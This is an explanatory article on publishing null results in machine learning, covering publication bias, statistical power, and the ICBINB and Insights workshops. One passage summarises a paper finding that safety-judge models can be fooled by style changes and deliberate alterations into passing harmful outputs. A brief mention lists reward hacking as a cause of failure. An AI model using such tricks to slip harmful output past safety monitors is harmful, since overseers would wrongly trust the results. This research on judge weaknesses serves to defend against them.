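# Publishing null results in machine learning: where it can be done and how it is judged

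## What a null result is and why most are never published

A null result occurs when an adequately run test shows no sign of the effect or improvement researchers were looking for. In machine learning, where programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, the test usually compares a new model, or a new way to train one, with an existing method (the baseline) on a standard set of problems (a benchmark). Often the new method does no better, so the researcher drops it and nobody outside the group learns that it was tried.

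### Null, negative and inconclusive results

A clear example of a null result comes from a comparison of optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's parameters during training. The usual default is AdamW. In *Optimizers for Diffusion Models*, Bolatov, Shulgin and colleagues (2026) compared it with six alternatives on four tasks. In one task, models learned to fill in masked characters in text8, 100 million characters of cleaned-up Wikipedia text. The team ran 100 trials per optimizer to find good settings, then did full training runs with each optimizer's best settings and three random seeds (a seed fixes the chance elements of a run). None of the alternatives beat AdamW; three tied with it and three did worse.

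This null result shows only that a large gain is unlikely on this task. The three that tied with AdamW all finished slightly ahead of it, by at most 0.008 bits per character, and a real gain of that size may well exist.

The term "negative result" covers null results, and also methods that do worse than people believed, proofs that something is impossible, and failed replications. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested ten rivals of AdamW after a series of papers had claimed that new optimizers train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Compared with AdamW with carefully chosen settings, none was more than 1.4 times as fast, and the advantage shrank to 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters. This is a negative result but not a null one, because there was still a gain, though much smaller than claimed.

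An inconclusive result leaves open whether the method does not work or the test was too weak or faulty to show that it does. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, examined AIME'24, a popular mathematics benchmark with only 30 questions. One question changes a model's score by about 3 percentage points, and the standard deviation of scores across random seeds on such small benchmarks was 5 to 15 points. Someone who tested a new training method once on AIME'24 and saw no gain would therefore learn almost nothing about whether the method works.

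Such a test lacks statistical power, the probability of detecting a real effect. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two chatbots, one of which 65% of people prefer. A survey of 100 people will show a significant preference more than 80% of the time, and 80% is the usual minimum for an adequate test. A survey of 25 people will show it only about 30% of the time. The same team found that tests on MRPC, a widely used language benchmark, could reliably detect improvements of about 1.6 percentage points, but papers claiming improvements on it reported an average of 0.6. A finding of no gain on MRPC was therefore usually inconclusive.

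*Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (Karl, Kemeter and colleagues, 2024) defines positive and negative results specifically for machine learning. Its "usual null hypothesis" is that a proposed method does not predict significantly better than existing methods on a relevant set of problems. A result is positive if researchers can reject this hypothesis and negative if they cannot. The paper distinguishes new-method negative results, in which a newly proposed method fails to beat the state of the art, from existing-method negative results, in which an established method performs worse than expected, as with the optimizers that Wen and colleagues retested.

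Read strictly, the definition also includes inconclusive results, since a weak test can fail to reject the hypothesis just as a strong one can. But there is a much better case for publishing null results than inconclusive ones.

Null results about existing methods have a better reputation than those about new methods, and Karl and colleagues say journals and conferences accept them more often. The standard example is a 1994 paper by Bengio and colleagues, which explains that recurrent networks, an early design for handling sequences, were hard to train because the training signal fades as it passes back through many steps. Three years later, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published the long short-term memory network, which was designed to address that weakness. Failures of new methods have no comparable example, and most abandoned projects are of this kind.

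### How the field publishes

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at large annual conferences. NeurIPS, one of the biggest, accepted 5,290 of 21,575 valid main-track submissions (24.52%) in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Other researchers review each paper by scoring it and writing comments, which the authors may answer in a rebuttal. An area chair weighs the exchange and recommends a decision, overseen by a senior area chair. In 2026 the process took more than four months, from the submission deadline on May 6 to decisions on September 24, according to the schedule in NeurIPS's call for papers.

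Conferences also host workshops, which are smaller meetings on a single theme with shorter papers. A few, such as "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", are specifically for negative results. Most workshops are non-archival, meaning that their papers do not enter permanent proceedings and authors can still submit them elsewhere. The organisers of the 2024 NeuroAI Workshop, for example, invited short versions of papers that were under review at the main conference. An archival paper counts as published, and its authors cannot normally publish the same work again. Journals are archival too, and most take submissions all year round. Anyone can also post a preprint, a paper that goes online without peer review, usually on the site arXiv.

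### The file drawer

Publication bias is the distortion of a literature that occurs when positive results are published more often than null ones. Its best-known image comes from the psychologist Robert Rosenthal's *The "file drawer problem" and tolerance for null results* (1979). In what he called the extreme view, journals contain the 5% of studies that came out positive by chance, while the 95% that found nothing sit in laboratory file drawers.

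Unpublished studies are hard to count because they are out of sight. In *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) traced what became of 221 survey experiments from a programme funded by the US National Science Foundation. The programme had run experiments for social scientists since 2002 and kept a public archive of every one, so the unpublished ones could be traced too. It had peer-reviewed each proposal and required adequate power, so small samples or careless design could not explain the null results.

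| Outcome of the experiment | Never written up | Written, not published | Published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null | 31 (65%) | 7 | 10 | 48 |
| Mixed | 10 (12%) | 32 | 40 | 82 |
| Strong | 4 (4%) | 31 | 56 | 91 |

Most of the null results that went unpublished never reached an editor. Of the 17 null results that were written up, 10 were published, compared with 56 of the 87 strong results that were written up. Franco and colleagues found no significant relationship between strength and publication among these papers, though with only 17 null papers the comparison is rather weak. They also had detailed emails from 26 researchers who had not written up their null results. Fifteen said they gave up because such results have no publication potential, including some who found the result interesting. Nine had moved on to other work. The remaining two later published papers supporting their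 original hypothesis, using smaller and less representative samples.

Pre-registration, in which researchers record a study publicly before running it, has not caught on in machine learning, so nobody can do the same count there. Null results may go unpublished even more often than in social science. Franco and colleagues argue that the social scientists they studied, who had spent months winning a grant, should have been unusually keen to salvage a paper. Many machine learning experiments take days and need nobody's approval, so researchers lose little by dropping one. Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues (2019), in *HARK Side of Deep Learning*, attribute the problem to both reluctant authors and selective journals, but think the two are difficult to separate, since authors may just be anticipating what editors want. *Reproducibility: The New Frontier in AI Governance* (2025) adds that negative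 results take time to write up and are likely to get few citations.

The most direct evidence from machine learning comes from one subfield. In *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, Lee (2026) cites a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 82 articles that used machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. Of these articles, 93% claimed to beat standard numerical methods, and 79% of those claims relied on comparisons with weak baselines.

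### What selective publication does to a literature

An example shows the damage done by publishing only positive results. Suppose researchers test 100 ideas, of which 10 really help. Their tests have 80% power, and each useless idea has a 5% chance of passing by luck.

| | Test shows a gain (published) | Test shows no gain (unpublished) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea really helps | 8 | 2 | 10 |
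| Idea does not help | 4.5 | 85.5 | 90 |
| Total | 12.5 | 87.5 | 100 |

Of the 12.5 published claims, 4.5 (36%) are false, compared with 2 of the 87.5 unpublished results (about 2%).

Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, used the same proportions for drug testing. The general formula is in Ioannidis (2005), *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*. Write R for the ratio of true ideas to false ones among those tested, 1 − β for the power and α for the false-positive rate. The share of positive findings that are true is then

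(1 − β)R / ((1 − β)R + α).

With R = 10/90 this gives 64%. The answer depends heavily on R, which nobody knows for machine learning. A reply to Colquhoun, *A counterview of 'An investigation of the false discovery rate'*, notes that if 55% of tested ideas are good, only 5% of positive findings are false.

Publishing the null results would leave the 36% unchanged, because the same 4.5 false claims would still be in print. It would, however, give readers evidence to weigh against those claims, which matters most when several groups test the same idea. Suppose five teams independently test each of the 100 ideas. Nearly all the good ideas now get at least one positive result, but so do about 20 of the 90 useless ones, so two thirds of the ideas with a published success are worthless. Readers can't tell which ones from the successes alone, but they can make a decent guess if they also see four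 null results next to one success. Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016), in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, modelled how a community's confidence in a claim changes with each new publication, and found that false claims frequently become accepted as fact unless enough negative results are published.

### The case for publishing, and the objections

Karl and colleagues argue mostly that leaving null results unpublished is wasteful. Thousands of researchers work on similar problems and have similar ideas. When an idea fails, the others don't read about it, so they try it again and pay for the computing again. They write that the field behaves like "a reinforcement learning algorithm without negative feedback", a program that gets feedback on its successes but not its mistakes. They also argue that researchers who must publish regularly will prefer projects that are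 unlikely to fail, which favours small adjustments to known methods over speculative ideas and leaves little reason to re-implement and check other people's work.

These claims are plausible but come without measurements. Karl and colleagues do not estimate how much computing goes to repeated failures, and they admit to some frustration over their own rejected papers.

Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, worries that AI systems that do research learn from a literature in which nearly everything seems to work. In psychology, about 92% of published hypotheses appear successful, but about 36% of findings replicated in a large test. Chauhan suggests that automated searching, writing and reviewing could each add to this distortion, by a combined factor of 2.18, but that figure is the product of three rough estimates and does not come from a working system. Lee notes that language models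 can now search failure reports that people would never have had time to read, but warns that a flood of low-effort reports might be worse than none.

Karl and colleagues answer four objections. Some critics fear that null results would lower the quality of the literature. Karl and colleagues concede that the average paper with a performance gain probably matters more than the average paper without one. But they treat performance as one noisy indicator among several, and argue that a sound experiment able to detect a difference can be worth reading even if it finds none. They also do not want negative results to become the majority. Critics worry too that authors would find some new quantity to chase in place of performance, to which they reply that authors already chase fashionable topics. They give a similar answer to the concern that only fashionable failures would be published, saying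 that this is also true of successes.

These last two replies show that null results would be no worse than what the field already publishes, which is a fairly low standard. They also depend on reviewers doing their job well. The remaining objection is harder to answer.

### Poor tuning and bugs

A method can fail because the idea is bad, but also because the researcher chose the wrong settings, tried it on the wrong problem, or made a mistake in the code. Readers therefore have reason to doubt a report that a method does not work.

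Karl and colleagues reply that the same doubt applies to successes. A small gain may come from a lucky setting or a convenient choice of data, so experiments need to be careful whichever way they turn out. For example, Wen and colleagues found that many optimizer papers used a poor learning rate, the setting that controls the size of each training step, for their AdamW baseline. Correcting the learning rate alone made training up to twice as fast for a model of 100 million parameters, as large a gain as many of the new optimizers had claimed.

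Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, show that the range of settings a researcher searches can change which of two methods appears better. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) compares two optimizers, Nesterov and Heavy Ball, on a small language model. Nesterov did better when the search covered nine learning rates, but Heavy Ball did better when it covered only four of those nine. Both searches look reasonable, and a researcher who had run only the smaller one could have reported in good faith that Nesterov fails to beat Heavy Ball.

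Still, positive and negative results are not fully symmetric. One good configuration is enough to show that a method can work, provided the comparison with the baseline was fair, but showing that it does not work requires a claim about all the configurations nobody tried. A bug in new code is also much more likely to hide a gain than to create one. Karl and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they note that people tend to associate implementation errors with negative results and fine-tuning with positive ones.

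If bugs and bad settings halved the power of the tests on the 100 ideas, from 80% to 40%, the researchers would miss 6 good ideas instead of 2, and 6 of their 91.5 null results, or about 7%, would be wrong. But if half of the 100 ideas had been good, the researchers would miss 30 of them at the same 40% power, and 39% of the null results would be wrong. So the objection has little force against long shots but a lot against ideas that had good reason to succeed. Unfortunately, failures of such promising ideas are also more interesting to read about. Karl and colleagues themselves say there is little sense in publishing a negative result that everyone could have predicted.

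The remedy is to show that the test could have come out the other way. Bolatov and colleagues do this almost by accident, because five of their six alternatives beat AdamW on at least one of the other tasks under the same training loop. A plain bug is therefore unlikely to explain why those five failed to beat it on text8. The sixth, Schedule-Free, lost to AdamW on the main measure in all four tasks, so its failure is harder to interpret. The team also disclosed that ten of its chosen settings still lay at the edge of the range it had searched, and it released its code, which Karl and colleagues consider even more important for negative results than for positive ones.

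Tuning and benchmarking this carefully took roughly 1,400 hours of GPU time (GPUs are the processors that do most machine learning work). A researcher who gives up on an idea after a week usually hasn't tested it this carefully, so the unpublished result is inconclusive. Turning it into a null result would take more time and computing on an idea that already looks like a failure.

Even a careful negative result does not always hold up. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), a follow-up to the paper by Wen and colleagues, used the same test set-up to try a modified version of Muon, one of the optimizers whose advantage had shrunk with model size. At 1.2 billion parameters, ordinary Muon again trained about 10% faster than AdamW. The modified version, which holds the overall size of weight matrices fixed during training, was 20 to 30% faster, and its lead grew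 as training went on.

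## The "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" workshops

"I Can't Believe It's Not Better" (ICBINB) is a series of workshops for machine learning research that did not turn out as hoped. The name is a pun on an American brand of margarine. The workshops take place at two of the field's big annual conferences, NeurIPS and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), and each workshop has its own theme.

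### From elegant ideas to biology

The first workshop took place on 12 December 2020. NeurIPS's *I Can't Believe It's Not Better!* (2020) describes an experience familiar to most researchers. Someone has an elegant idea that the literature supports and colleagues admire, but "once we sit down to implement the idea, it doesn't work". Checking the code for bugs and redoing the derivations doesn't help. The organisers invited researchers to present such ideas, explain why they should have worked and suggest why they didn't.

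The organisers restricted the workshop to probabilistic machine learning, in which researchers write down their assumptions about how their data arose and then calculate what the data imply. Choosing the assumptions, doing the calculation (inference) and checking the resulting model are distinct stages. They thought this separation would make a disappointing idea easier to criticise, since one can ask at which stage it went wrong.

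Later workshops covered more ground. The subject in 2022 was deep learning in general. NeurIPS's *I Can't Believe It's Not Better* (2022) noted that researchers still could not fully explain why neural networks generalise so well or why some optimizers work better than others. The organisers' invitation to an informal gathering, NeurIPS's *ICBINB In-Person Meet-Up*, indicates their motives by asking whether publication incentives put too much emphasis on tables with "shiny bold numbers" (papers usually print the best score in bold). In 2023 the theme was the failures of foundation models, large models that people adapt to many tasks. That year's *Call for Papers* also welcomed surprising negative results unrelated to foundation models.

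The 2025 workshop, at ICLR in Singapore, was about deep learning that does well on benchmarks but disappoints in practice, for example in healthcare, robotics or education. The organisers say in ICLR's *I Can't Believe It's Not Better* (2025) that the series exists to promote "slow science" and a community that discusses surprising and negative results. Their home page, ICBINB's *Why don't deep learning approaches always deliver as expected*, adds that people usually discuss such failures only within their own field, even when failures in other fields have similar causes. The organisers hoped to find causes that several fields share, such as poor labels or data that differ from the training data.

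The next workshop, at ICLR in Rio de Janeiro on 27 April 2026, was about the limits of large language models. The programme in ICLR's *I Can't Believe It's Not Better* (2026) lists about three dozen papers. A workshop on how AI fails in biology will follow at NeurIPS on 11 December 2026. It has an entirely different team of organisers and about 30 papers, according to NeurIPS's *I Can't Believe It's Not Better (ICBINB)* (2026).

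These changes of theme affect where a failed project can be submitted. The organisers of the April workshop listed alignment as a topic, including failures of safety tuning, weak resistance to adversarial prompts, and models whose goals drift after release. A failed attempt to make language models safer therefore had an obvious place there, but it has no obvious place in the December workshop unless it concerns biology.

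### What the 2026 call required

For the April workshop, ICBINB invited both studies of important limitations of language models and promising attempts to overcome a common problem that "fall short of the expected gains". Full-length papers of either kind had to include a problem, a proposed solution, an observed outcome and a reason for the failure.

Authors had to state the problem precisely, including its setting (such as clinical decisions or long tasks that require software tools), their assumptions, the measure of success and the improvement they wanted. They had to describe a solution from earlier literature, including how and under what conditions people expected it to work. They then had to report in numbers what failed to improve, by how much, and whether anything became worse or unstable. The organisers wanted these results to include error bars, the computing budget, and details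 of the data and random seeds.

Lastly, authors had to investigate why the solution had failed. The organisers suggested possible causes, such as test data leaking into the training set, too little computing power or memory, and a badly specified objective that the model learned to exploit (reward hacking). Authors had to support their explanation with diagnostic experiments or ablations (runs with one component removed). They also had to say under what conditions the failure occurs and what other researchers should do about it.

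The error bars and seeds help readers tell null results from inconclusive ones by showing how large a gain the experiment might have missed. But the organisers did not explicitly ask how widely authors had searched for good settings. This omission matters because the range of the search alone can determine which of two methods looks better, as it did with the Nesterov and Heavy Ball optimizers.

The 2020 ICBINB workshop was less demanding about explanations. In their call, the organisers wrote that explaining a failure was preferable but "not essential if the paper demonstrates why the negative result is of interest". They required authors to criticise their own method and encouraged ablations. In the 2026 call, the organisers asked for an investigation "and ideally an answer", so authors had to look for the cause of a failure but could admit that they had not found it.

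There is a good argument for the stricter rule that authors must explain why a method failed. An author who can show what the method did instead of working as intended largely answers the suspicion that there was a bug. But finding out why something failed often takes longer than finding out that it failed, and a researcher who has already given up on the idea has little reason to spend that time. Authors who must give a reason may also settle for one that only sounds plausible, and a short paper leaves little room to test it.

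A second difference probably matters more for abandoned projects. The 2020 workshop had one track for failures of new approaches and another, "Questioning default practices", for problems with widely used metrics, baselines and datasets. These correspond roughly to the new-method and existing-method negative results of Karl and colleagues. In 2026 the solution was supposed to come from "prior literature", and authors had to explain why it had not worked as expected from that literature. Taken literally, this excludes a researcher's own new idea. The organisers almost certainly did not mean that, because they also invited promising ideas that fell short. Still, an author whose own idea had failed would have been wise to present it as a test of something already published.

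The organisers also accepted "tiny papers" of at most two pages, which did not need all four elements. A tiny paper only had to point out a challenge involving language models and describe the negative outcome. This is the most realistic format for someone who dropped an idea after a week or two of work.

| | 2020 | 2026, full length | 2026, tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main text | up to 8 pages | up to 4 pages | up to 2 pages |
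| Reason for the failure | preferable | investigation required | optional |
| Wait between deadline and decision | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| Archival publication | for papers that reviewers nominated | authors' choice | authors' choice |

Four weeks is quick compared with the four months or more that NeurIPS spends on main-track papers. The four-page limit excluded references, and authors could add appendices of any length, but reviewers did not have to read them. This is especially awkward for null results, because much of the evidence that a test was adequate, such as the settings tried and the results for each seed, would normally go in an appendix.

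The workshop was in person, so authors also had to consider the cost of travelling to Rio. ICLR requires all its workshops to accept short papers, partly to bring in people who would not otherwise take part, and it lets short-paper authors apply for financial help to attend. The ICBINB organisers said they welcomed first-time authors.

### Review, awards and archival status

In ICBINB's *Reviewer guidelines* for 2026, the organisers told reviewers to identify the negative outcome and assess how well the paper investigates it. Reviewers then judged the paper's rigour and transparency, the novelty and significance of its insights, the clarity of its writing and its fit with the theme. The criteria did not include outperforming earlier methods. In 2020 the list included "vulnerability and honesty in discussion", particularly for authors writing about their own method. The 2026 call omits this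 item but includes novelty and reproducibility, so its criteria look more like those of an ordinary conference.

Reviewers could also nominate papers for talks and for two awards. The Entropic Award was for the most surprising negative result, and the Didactic Award was for the clearest explanation. The talks were short; for example, *Lost in Translation* (ICLR 2026), a spotlight talk about why leading language models struggle with French, had a five-minute slot.

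Karl and colleagues argue that there is little point in publishing a failure that everyone could have predicted. If they are right, it makes sense to have a prize for surprising failures, such as the Entropic Award. However, a failure is most surprising when the idea had good reason to succeed, and null results about such ideas are the most likely to be wrong, as in the example of the 100 ideas. The winner therefore deserves an especially careful check for bugs and poor settings.

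When the call went out, the organisers had not yet settled whether the workshop would have archival proceedings, but they promised a non-archival option either way. By late December, Williams (2025) had announced on their behalf, in *ICLR 2026 Workshop*, that authors could choose between archival and non-archival publication.

Authors who hope to turn the work into a full conference paper should choose the non-archival option and also check the conference's rules, since NeurIPS has one about work already shown at workshops. Those who have abandoned the project and plan no follow-up lose nothing by choosing the archival option, which gives them a permanent publication that others can cite.

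### What gets in

The archival volume from the 2025 workshop, *I Can't Believe It's Not Better* (Proceedings of Machine Learning Research, 2025), contains 14 papers. The one closest to AI safety, *Know Thy Judge*, is about safety judges, which are language models that decide whether another model's output is harmful. Developers rely on the accuracy of these judges to score safety benchmarks, to automate the search for prompts that make a model misbehave, and to block harmful outputs while a model is in use.

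The team tested commonly used judges in two ways. They first changed superficial features of the outputs, such as style, and measured the false negative rate, the share of harmful outputs that a judge classifies as safe. This rate rose by as much as 0.24 on the same dataset. They then altered the outputs deliberately to fool the judge, and some judges classified every harmful output as safe.

Suppose an attack on a model produces 100 harmful answers. A judge that misses 5% of them will count 95 successful attacks. If a change in style raises its miss rate by 24 percentage points, the same judge will count only 71, and the model will look safer even though it isn't. The team warns that a low attack success rate may give a false sense of security for this reason.

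*Know Thy Judge* reports a negative result for an existing method, since the judges were already in wide use. A paper on surgical images in the same volume reports one for a new method. The researchers wanted to generate pictures of rare surgical scenes, which requires a model that can handle instruments and background separately. They tried to split the model's compressed representation of each image into those two parts using von Mises–Fisher distributions, which describe how directions cluster in space. When they tested the method on Cholec80, a collection of videos of gallbladder operations, it learned to divide the images by pixel brightness instead of separating instruments from background.

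This failure is useful to read about because the authors say what the method learned instead. Anyone trying something similar now knows to check whether brightness alone could produce the split. The authors also released their code.

Another paper in the volume shows how a null result can be inconclusive. A team tested whether graph transformers, a newer type of network for data made up of nodes and connections, classify maps of brain connectivity better than older graph networks do. They found no major advantage. But when they removed all the connections from the data, both types of network remained just as accurate. If the connections make no difference to accuracy, results on this dataset cannot show which network uses them better. The team drew a similar lesson and called for a closer look at the benchmark.

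Judging by the abstracts, only two of the 14 papers mainly present a new method that failed to beat existing ones. One is the surgical paper. The other proposes a way to estimate how uncertain a network's predictions are, and reports that it performs "on par with existing approaches", which the authors present as promising. Most of the rest find fault with established models, benchmarks or practices. In one, simple linear baselines consistently beat large forecasting models on data from cloud computing. In another, simple rules of thumb match or outperform neural networks at predicting links in networks that change over time. A couple of the papers report improvements.

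Karl and colleagues noticed a preference for negative results about existing methods over those about new ones, and this preference seems to hold even at a workshop devoted to negative results. Reviewers may not be the cause, since people may submit fewer failures of their own methods or prefer to keep them out of the archival volume, which holds only about half of the papers accepted that year. A researcher with an abandoned project will find few examples to follow in these proceedings.

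### The AI Scientist's submissions

The 2025 workshop also received three papers written by the AI Scientist, a system that uses language models to generate research ideas, search the literature, write and run code, and produce a finished paper. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The researchers had permission from the workshop's organisers, ICLR's leadership and a university ethics board. Reviewers knew that some submissions were machine-written but not which ones. The researchers had decided beforehand to withdraw all three papers whatever the outcome, because they did not want to set a precedent before the field had agreed on rules for such work.

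The workshop reviewed 43 papers, including these three. One of them received scores of 6, 7 and 6, where 6 means "weak accept" and 7 means "accept". Its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's average acceptance threshold, and the organisers said they would very probably have accepted it if the team had not withdrawn it. The other two did not reach the threshold.

The successful paper reported a null result, which Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) summarise in an earlier account of the system. The paper tested a way to improve compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. When a network processes a sequence, it forms an internal representation at each step. The AI Scientist added a penalty for large changes between consecutive steps, hypothesising that this would encourage the network to build up meaning from parts. In tests on artificial arithmetic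 expressions, the penalty produced no significant improvement and sometimes made performance worse.

The reviewers liked the clear account of the difficulty and the willingness to report a negative result, but they complained that the paper did not properly explain why the penalty should have helped. This is a serious criticism because readers learn very little from the failure of an idea that had little reason to work.

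The team found further problems when they reviewed the paper themselves. The paper was unclear about which part of the network the penalty applied to, some figure captions were inaccurate, and the training and test data may have overlapped. The possible overlap matters most, because a network trained on many of the test expressions can score well by memorising them, which leaves little room for better generalisation to raise the score. The result may therefore have been inconclusive.

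Even so, the paper ranked in roughly the top 45% of submissions. The workshop accepted 70% of the papers it received, compared with 32% at the ICLR main conference. Acceptance rates are an imperfect measure of standards, since the two venues receive different kinds of work, but the team's own judgment is also consistent with a lower standard at the workshop. They thought this paper was good enough for the workshop and that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

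A clear, technically sound account of something that did not work had a good chance of acceptance, even with a thin rationale and without broad experiments. This is fairly encouraging for human authors but less so for readers, because reviewers may accept a null result without establishing that the test could have detected an effect.

Three papers are too few to estimate how often such a system would succeed. One acceptance in three is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 91% (the exact 95% confidence interval). It also doesn't show that the machine's papers were worse than the others, because at an acceptance rate of 70%, three typical submissions would produce one acceptance or none about 22% of the time. The team did not edit the text, but they chose the most promising outputs from a larger batch by hand at each stage and submitted only properly formatted papers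 whose code ran correctly.

The experiment also cannot show whether the negative result helped or hurt the paper's chances. That would require comparing the paper with similar ones that reported gains, preferably judged by the same reviewers.

The organisers of the 2026 workshop did not forbid machine-written papers, but they asked authors to disclose any use of language models in a paragraph that did not count towards the page limit. Lee's worry about a flood of low-effort failure reports applies more to a workshop like this one than to most venues, because its papers are short, its acceptance rate is high, and its organisers are seeking null results.

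## The Insights from Negative Results workshop and earlier venues that stopped

Natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, has had a workshop for negative results since 2020. The Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP, or Insights, takes place alongside the field's large conferences. Its papers go into the ACL Anthology, the free online archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Earlier venues for negative results did not last as long, and one of them, a journal, published a single issue.

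### What Insights accepts

In their call for the seventh edition, the organisers of the Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP blame NLP's "near-universal focus on improvements in benchmarks" for discouraging research that tests hypotheses. They also make the same argument about waste as Karl and colleagues, and include carbon emissions in it.

The Insights organisers accept reports that a reasonable way of training or prompting a model failed, that part of a published model contributes less than its inventors thought, or that a trivial baseline does suspiciously well. They also accept proofs that a method should not work, evidence that a published result changes with the hardware or random seed, and reports of flaws in popular datasets or metrics. Someone reporting a failed training method should offer "some explanation/hypothesis", which is less than the investigation that ICBINB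 required in 2026. The organisers also take preliminary results from unusual approaches.

The 2026 call for the Association for Computational Linguistics' *Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP* lists three topics that were not in the previous year's call. One is failures to follow policies, such as when a method optimised to avoid some output still produces it. The others are unforeseen consequences in agentic systems (AI systems that act with some independence) and problems with using language models as judges. Many failed safety projects would fit one of these topics.

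Papers can have up to four pages, excluding references. In 2026 authors had to submit by 1 June and could expect a decision on 3 July. They could present online, which saves travel costs. If another venue had rejected their paper, they could send in the old reviews and their response. The new reviewers would not see these, but the organisers could take into account that the authors had already revised the paper. This should help papers with null results in particular, since many of them have probably been rejected before.

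Publication is archival. The only non-archival option is an abstract of one or two pages about work that appears elsewhere.

The organisers scheduled the 2026 edition for late October in Budapest, alongside EMNLP, one of the main NLP conferences. They planned to ask each accepted paper's authors to nominate the paper that reported the original positive result, so both sides could discuss it in a joint session. This suits negative results about existing methods, but an author whose own new idea failed usually has no such paper to nominate.

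### How many papers it publishes

The Anthology's page for the *Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP* lists one paper too many for both 2022 and 2025 because it counts the front matter (title page, introduction and programme). For 2022 it lists 26 papers, while the organisers' introduction to that year's proceedings, Association for Computational Linguistics' *The Third Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP* (2022), reports 25 acceptances. For 2025 it lists 17, but the organisers accepted 16. The second row of the table assumes that the Anthology counted the front matter in the other years too.

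| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthology's count | 19 | 21 | 26 | 15 | 20 | 17 |
| Without front matter | 18 | 20 | 25 | 14 | 19 | 16 |

Insights has published 112 papers in six editions, or about 19 a year. This is a normal size for an NLP workshop, but tiny compared with the field. The volumes in the Anthology's *Other Workshops and Events (2026)* include some with as few as 7 papers and others with as many as 35. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 papers in 2025, 47 times as many as Insights has published in total, though the comparison is rough because NeurIPS covers much more than language.

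The numbers are small because few papers are submitted, not because reviewing is strict. The introduction to the 2025 proceedings, Association for Computational Linguistics' *The 5th Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP* (2025) (actually the sixth), reports 25 submissions, and the organisers accepted 64% of them. Even if they had accepted all 25, the volume would have been no bigger than the one from 2022, when they received 44. This fits what Franco and colleagues found in social science, where most null results were never written up.

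The workshop's volumes do not contain all the negative results in NLP. The call for EMNLP's main conference, in LINGUIST List's *2026 Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing*, also invited negative findings and failed reproductions, and an author who can get into the main conference has good reason to prefer it. Some authors may also dislike the label "negative results". Noah Smith, a prominent NLP researcher, connected the idea with assumptions he considers mostly harmful to research and researchers in an invited talk at the workshop.

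### What the papers report

Judging by the abstracts in *The Sixth Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP* (2025), about five of the 16 papers describe the authors' own method working less well than they had hoped. Two of the 14 papers at ICBINB in 2025 did the same. Someone writing up an abandoned project will therefore find more examples to follow at the Insights workshop, though three of its 16 papers mainly report success.

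One of the five concerns in-context learning, in which a user puts worked examples into the prompt instead of retraining the model. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Corrective In-Context Learning*, expected a model to classify texts better if the prompt also showed its earlier mistakes with the right answers. The model consistently did worse, and its performance fell further as the prompt included more corrections. This trend makes the result more convincing, because a test that was too weak would probably not show a steady decline.

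Another of the five is harder to interpret. *Aligning Sizes of Intermediate Layers by LoRA Adapter for Knowledge Distillation* (Suzuki, Yamada and Tokunaga, 2025) tested a new version of a compression method that trains a small model to imitate a large model's intermediate layers. The new version did not beat existing methods. But the conventional version did not beat plain imitation of the large model either, as earlier studies had found it did. Either those studies were wrong or this set-up could not reveal the gain, and in the second case the new version's failure is only weak evidence against it.

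A paper from the 2022 workshop contains both a fair test and a doubtful one. Language models represent words as vectors, and several studies had found these vectors bunched in a narrow cone. Other researchers developed ways to spread them out, hoping to make better use of the space, and reported small gains. *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* (Ding, Martinkus and colleagues, 2022) tested three of these methods and found no consistent improvement. It offers as an explanation an earlier study's finding that the vectors are already well spread within local clusters.

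One of the methods, cosine regularisation, penalises vectors for pointing in similar directions. With the language model BERT, it raised accuracy on one question-answering task from 88.8% to 89.6% but lowered the score on a test of grammatical judgement from 53.2 to 46.9. The model had clearly learned the tasks, but the method didn't reliably help. Another method, spectrum control, scored exactly 0 on the grammar test and got identical scores in every run on two other tasks, as would happen if the model gave the same answer to every question. For those tasks, the result looks more like a training failure than a fair test of whether spreading out the vectors helps.

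### Language-specific neurons

Language models perform much worse in languages with little training text. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, tested whether they could improve a model's performance in such a language by adjusting only the neurons (the individual units of a network) that are active mainly for that language. Earlier researchers had developed techniques for finding these neurons. The idea had good reason to work, because if these neurons hold much of the model's ability in the language, adjusting them alone might improve it with little computation.

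The first step was to find the neurons. One of the techniques, language activation probability entropy, starts by measuring how often each neuron is active on text in each of k languages. Dividing these rates by their sum gives shares p₁, …, pₖ, and the neuron's entropy is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₖ log pₖ).

H is zero if the neuron responds to only one language and reaches its maximum, log k, if it responds equally to all k languages. The neurons with the lowest entropy count as language-specific. The team also set thresholds on the activation probabilities.

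They then fine-tuned the selected neurons in Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. They tested the models in low-resource languages on XNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and XQuAD, which tests how well it answers questions about a passage. The interventions did not improve performance on these tasks.

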